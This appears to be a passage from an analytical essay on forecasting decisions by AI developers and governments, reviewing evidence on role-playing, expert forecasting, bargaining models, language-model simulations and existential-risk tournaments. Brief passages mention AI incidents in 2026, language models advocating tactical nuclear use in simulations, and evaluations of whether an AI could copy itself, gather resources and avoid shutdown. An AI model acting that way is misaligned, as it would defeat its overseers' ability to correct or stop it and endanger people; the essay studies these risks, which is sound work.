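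She could also have updated on each decision as it came. Suppose that at the start of 2026 she thought these companies were equally likely to be pure racers or cautious racers of the kind just described. She gave pure racers an 80% chance of weakening a safety promise that year and a 10% chance of pausing training over safety, and gave cautious racers chances of 40% and 60%. After the February decision alone, she should have been 67% confident that they were pure racers. If the two decisions are independent within each type, pure racers would have done both with a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and cautious racers with a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. So after the pauses, she should have been 75% confident that they were cautious racers.

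Only a decision that set Anthropic back more would show how cautious it is. Amodei says that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. An extension of several months while OpenAI released better models would be hard to explain as self-interest. We won't learn much if pre-training starts in January as planned, because either a cautious company or a self-interested one could do that.

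### What a government would need to see

The racing game predicted the American government better than it predicted the companies. A president who thinks that China will go ahead whatever he does, and that the winner will gain a great deal, has the same reason to race as the developer in the first table. In September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. This is consistent with the game, because two rivals can race and still both want to know when a strange cyberattack was an accident.

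The accord shows that a president may also want to take credit for safety while the companies bear the cost, without having to slow anything down. A forecaster who took this aim into account would have expected voluntary promises from the companies instead of binding limits.

AI systems clearly caused the incidents of 2026, but the damage was limited and developers could say that they had found the fault, so these were not the kind of incidents that Cappelen and colleagues expect to lead to bans. Anthropic told investors that a testing partner had left an internet connection on by mistake. Cappelen and colleagues had warned that people would be tempted to explain accidents as human error, and when they do, the natural response is to correct the error.

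So a forecaster should expect further incidents of this kind to lead to more pauses and repairs, and should consider binding rules much more likely after something worse. Suppose she gives a 20% chance to a much larger accident in 2027 that nobody can blame on a simple mistake. She gives binding rules for all leading developers that year a 35% chance if the accident happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Her total probability of binding rules is 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 15%, the figure in the table of Anthropic's choices.

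## How accurate forecasts of human decisions have been

Even if it is legitimate to assign probabilities to human choices, those probabilities could be worthless. An astrologer, for example, can publish consistent probabilities about what governments will do next year. To find out how accurate such forecasts are, we have to compare past ones with what people went on to do.

### Thinking about a conflict and acting it out

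In 1999 the New Zealand government split its electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a private competitor, wanted to know how they would behave, so its executives took the roles of the rival managers in a series of trading games. The players' behaviour seemed so far from sensible to the executives that Contact ignored the result. One of its managers later said that game theory had been no help, but that the role-playing had predicted what happened and Contact had suffered for ignoring it.

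Kesten Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tells this story and then tests whether it was a fluke. He chose six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a nurses' strike over pay and a dispute between American football players and team owners. Everyone read the same descriptions. One group of 290 people judged what the parties would decide, 21 game theorists made forecasts using whatever methods they thought best, and 933 people role-played the conflicts. A forecast was correct if it matched the real decision.

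Green also emailed 474 addresses he had used to recruit game theorists and asked for evidence that game theory predicts real conflicts. He got 18 responses, several of them automatic, and none contained substantive evidence.

*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the comparison to eight conflicts. *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009) tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. Green and Armstrong asked 27 naval postgraduates, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students to think about how each party would see the situation before predicting what the parties would do.

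| Method | Six conflicts (2002) | Eight conflicts (2004) | Nine conflicts (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 28% | 32% | |
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% | |
| Thinking about the roles | | | 31% (experts), 33% (students) |
| Acting out the roles | 64% | 62% | 60% |

Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time in the nine conflicts. So thinking about the roles hardly helped, but acting them out roughly doubled accuracy.

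The three studies share several conflicts, so they are not separate confirmations. The 158 role-plays of 2002 also produced only six tests of the method against reality. The researchers favour their own method, too. In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong argued that Green's design had favoured game theory, so the true advantage of role-playing was probably larger, but he was Green's collaborator. The gap is wide enough to take seriously, though nine conflicts are too few to estimate how often role-playing would succeed elsewhere.

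The role thinkers did about as well as guessing, which is a problem for the intentional stance because they were using something very close to it, predicting decisions from people's beliefs and aims. The role players were more accurate, but they had no better information about those beliefs and aims. They read similar descriptions and then reacted to one another. This suggests that the descriptions contained enough to predict many of the decisions, but that a person thinking alone couldn't work out what would happen once each side responded to the other's threats, offers and insults.

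We may still be able to predict what Mrs Gardner's husband will do, because he wants to come home with the wine and nobody is trying to stop him. But the intentional stance seems to fail as a method for one person to follow when several parties with opposed aims keep changing each other's options, as in a nuclear crisis or a race between AI developers.

A forecaster could also have people act out a crisis to predict what decision-makers will do. Armstrong's 2001 chapter *Role Playing* describes American officers who acted out the bombing of North Vietnam before it happened. They found that limited bombing would fail and that not bombing would be better than either limited or unlimited bombing. The president chose limited bombing, and it failed. This is one memorable success, and we don't know how many military games led to wrong forecasts. Players in a nuclear game also know that they are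 in no real danger, so they may choose differently than leaders would in a real crisis.

Forecasting with structured analogies takes fewer resources than role-playing. The forecaster lists past conflicts that resemble the present one, rates how similar each is, and predicts the decision that the closest match suggests. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, people using this method were right 45% of the time, compared with 62% for role-playing. The method is hard to apply to unprecedented events because it relies on similar past cases.

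Imagining someone else's point of view can fail even when there is no conflict. According to ACCA's *A matter of perspective*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley and his colleagues ran 25 experiments in which 2,816 Americans and Israelis predicted what other people thought, felt or preferred. Trying to take the other person's perspective never made them more accurate and seemed to make them less so. In Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise*, Epley argues that this is because the exercise depends on already knowing what it is like to be the other person. He recommends asking people instead. A forecaster can't usually question a president, but she can read what he has said and talk to people who have worked for him.

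### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

In the best-known test of political forecasting, which began in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of probability estimates from 284 experts for events such as whether a government would fall or a country would go to war. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did about as well as random guessing, and that simple rules such as "the recent trend will continue" did better. Accuracy was above chance for the near future but fell towards chance for forecasts three to five years ahead. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

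Tetlock's later results were more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which teams forecast hundreds of political and economic events, and his team won. He called its 58 best forecasters from the first year superforecasters. On yes-or-no questions, their average Brier penalty that year was equivalent to 0.125, compared with 0.185 for everyone else on the team. Answering 50% every time would have given a penalty of 0.25. Some of the gap between the two groups must have been luck, because he chose the superforecasters for their scores. But a gap due only to luck would have shrunk in later years, and this one grew. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

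Many of the questions were about decisions, so this is good evidence that careful people can forecast choices over a few months. It is much weaker evidence for longer periods. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that most research on this kind of forecasting covers horizons of two years or less. The typical question in one large comparison stayed open for 214 days.

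Tetlock and colleagues published a longer test in 2023. They checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some 25 years ahead, about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not border changes. Rosenberg and colleagues summarise the results as showing that experts could still beat simple base rates over 25 years on some questions, but were much less accurate than over two years. Building a bomb takes years and usually leaves traces, which probably makes it easier to forecast than most decisions.

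Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 was a harder case because it depended so heavily on one man. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, reports the probabilities from Metaculus, a forecasting website where she then worked. Its users' combined probability of an invasion before 2023 was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January, and 70% on 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The forecasts moved in the right direction, but anyone who wanted two months' notice would have seen a probability below 50%. This is a single case chosen by an employee, so it can't show how accurate the site is in general.

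### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita claims far greater accuracy for game theory than Green found in his experiments. He has forecast political decisions for governments and companies since the early 1980s, and he often cites a CIA evaluation that found his model about 90% accurate.

To use the model, analysts list everyone with a say in the decision and estimate what outcome each player wants, how much influence they have, and how much they care about the issue. A computer then simulates rounds of bargaining in which players decide whom to pressure and whether to give way. The model is a numerical version of Allison's Model III, in which officials bargain over what the government will do.

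A much simpler calculation shows how much the inputs alone can predict. Suppose three ministries are arguing about a carbon tax, and we calculate each ministry's weight by multiplying its influence by how much it cares about the issue.

| Ministry | Tax it wants, per tonne | Influence | How much it cares | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | $20 | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Environment | $100 | 20 | 1.0 | 20 |
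| Industry | $0 | 35 | 1.0 | 35 |

The weighted average, (45 × 20 + 20 × 100 + 35 × 0)/100 = $29, is a forecast of the compromise made without game theory.

Critics complain that the 90% figure is hard to check. Many of the forecasts were secret or belonged to paying clients, so outsiders can't count the misses, and he has not always published the details of his software. The experts on the country who supply the model's numbers may also have been able to predict the outcome roughly without it. Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who defended the method in 1995, reported that conventional analysis had been right about as often, though the model's forecasts were more precise. If so, many of the decisions must have been fairly easy to predict.

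Some of the record is public. In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita published a forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Rafsanjani would emerge as Iran's leaders after Ayatollah Khomeini, which they did in 1989. *The European Union Decides* (2006) tested several bargaining models on 162 disputed issues in European legislation. Weighted averages like the one above did about as well as the more elaborate models, or better. In 2011 Bueno de Mesquita responded with a new model that beat its competitors in most tests on the same data. This result is encouraging, but he designed the model after the decisions were known, so forecasts published in advance would be a fairer test.

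Much of the accuracy probably comes from the interviews. Somebody who has found out what every important player wants, and how much each cares, has already done what Epley recommends.

### Simulating people with language models

Role-playing is slow and needs a group of people, so researchers have begun using language models to play the parts. So far, the models have predicted averages and simple choices better than what a particular person will do.

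In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions as each person. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the model would get 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% right.

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model they had further trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all the experiments, it predicted the choices of people whose data it had not been trained on better than psychologists' own models did. In another test that year, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared real people with "digital twins" they had built from those people's answers to hundreds of questions. Across 19 new studies,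 the correlation between what a person did and what the twin did was only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

Simulated governments are harder to test, since there are few real nuclear crises to compare them with. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models playing the roles of similar teams. The humans and the models broadly agreed but differed significantly on some actions. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites an analysis in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations, although no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Lohn adds that the simulated world was a contest between two powers, like the world of about 1960, and that we don't know how far leaders would defer to such advice.

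So the 95% probably describes how language models behave rather than what presidents would do. That figure would matter a great deal if presidents began to follow the models. Replaying old crises is a weak test, because the training data of a model that plays Kennedy in 1962 include how the crisis ended. Researchers need to have models simulate decisions that people make after the training data end, and then count how often the simulations match what people decided.

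### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament about threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts in four stages, first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. The organisers paid participants for persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy.

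| Median forecast for AI by 2100 | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

"Catastrophe" here meant the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, a much lower threshold than existential catastrophe. Neither group persuaded the other of much, even after months of discussion.

Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case everyone who said 0% will get a perfect score. The record therefore favours whoever gave the lowest number, even if the true risk was high and humanity was lucky.

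The organisers tried to get round this with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. It has worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some tests, such as predicting the effects of Covid policies. But because it rewards agreement, a forecaster can score well on extinction by making the same error as the other skilled forecasters.

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an outcome, so those forecasts could be checked. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both underestimated progress in AI and were too hopeful about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was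 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters easily beat members of the public, but they didn't beat simple predictions that nothing would change or that trends would continue. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the prediction that trends would continue. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that forecasters could predict a sudden change of policy.

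Accuracy on these short-term questions also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk, so it gives us little reason to favor the higher estimates or the lower ones.

### Where sceptics and worriers disagree

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's views.

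The median worried participant started at 25% and finished at 20%, while the median sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. They remained this far apart even though both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with medians of 88% for the worried and 90% for the sceptics.

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Only the last is directly about human choices, though choices affect the others too. The researchers don't say how much of the disagreement each explains.

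A rough calculation suggests that different expectations about society's response can't explain most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Suppose the groups agreed about everything else, including how dangerous AI would be after a bad response and after a good one. The danger after a bad response would have to be at least 20%, since that is the worried group's overall figure. To get an overall figure of 0.12%, the sceptics would have to put the probability of a bad response at no more than 0.12/20, or 0.6%. Hardly anyone is 99.4% confident that governments and companies will respond well to a new danger, so the groups must also disagree about the danger itself.

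Participants' forecasts of human choices did affect their risk estimates, though. Six worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them gave policy responses as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were paying far more attention to AI. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination and a slowdown in research now looked more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which they had mostly not considered in their original estimate.

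The groups also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer should close only about 5% of the gap on average. Their views were closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics mostly expected the danger to arrive later, which would leave people more time to respond.

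### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore these estimates. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, they say, and nobody can justify a figure like 10%. They don't object in principle to giving one-off events a probability, and they are happy for private companies to use such forecasts.

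Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can use past cases, as car insurers do, but no past case is much like human extinction caused by AI. She can use a theory, as astronomers do with asteroids, but there is no reliable theory of how technology and government will develop. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement based on her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction, just as it wouldn't convince us if a successful election forecaster said aliens were about to land.

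They also argue that track records can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to an event whose real probability is one in a million, her expected Brier penalty is only about 0.01², or 0.0001, higher than if she had given the real probability. An ordinary forecast of 90% that turns out wrong adds a penalty of 0.81, as much as 8,100 of those exaggerations. In their own example, which mixes rare and common events, detecting the exaggeration with Brier scores would take around a trillion forecasts.

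They go too far when they conclude that nobody could detect her exaggeration. Of 500 unrelated events that she put at 1%, about five should happen. The chance that none does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so if none did, that would be strong evidence that she exaggerates. But it would only show that she exaggerates in general, not whether she is wrong about AI, and their point about skill not carrying over would still stand.

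Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would keep numerical forecasts but ask for more than one number in each. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. Lohn calls the evidence for a star, 1/6, the "Belief" in a star. The "Plausibility" is 4/6, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star, the two blank sides. If you had to give one probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

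On this approach, an expert who gives a 25% risk of catastrophe could mean either of two things. She might have solid evidence for and against catastrophe that supports the figure, or she might have almost no evidence either way, so that her Belief is 0.1% and her Plausibility is 99.7%. A minister has good reason to ask which she means, because in the second case it may be best to fund research before doing anything drastic. The minister would still have to decide how to act on the answer.

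Hickman replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to give a number are still relying on one. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the risk might be negligible and that restricting AI development would probably make existential risk worse, and she asks by how much. A reader, Aryeh Englander, made a similar objection in the comments on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He asked how anyone can be confident that restrictions would backfire if the forecasts are too unreliable to support restrictions.

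This reply is right about that claim, which is a forecast of how companies and governments would behave under restrictions. It is less convincing against their view that whoever wants to restrict people bears the burden of proof, because that is a principle about the use of power, and someone could hold it without knowing how large the risk is. They recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

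But a government that follows this principle still acts as though the risk were below some level. Suppose a law would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that the government counts as a $100 trillion loss. The law pays for itself if the risk is above 0.1%, because a tenth of 0.1% of $100 trillion is $10 billion. Ministers who reject it as too expensive are treating the risk as smaller than that, even if nobody has written down a probability. On these invented figures, the median worried participant in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, at 20%, would support the law, and the median sceptic, at 0.12%, would narrowly support it too.
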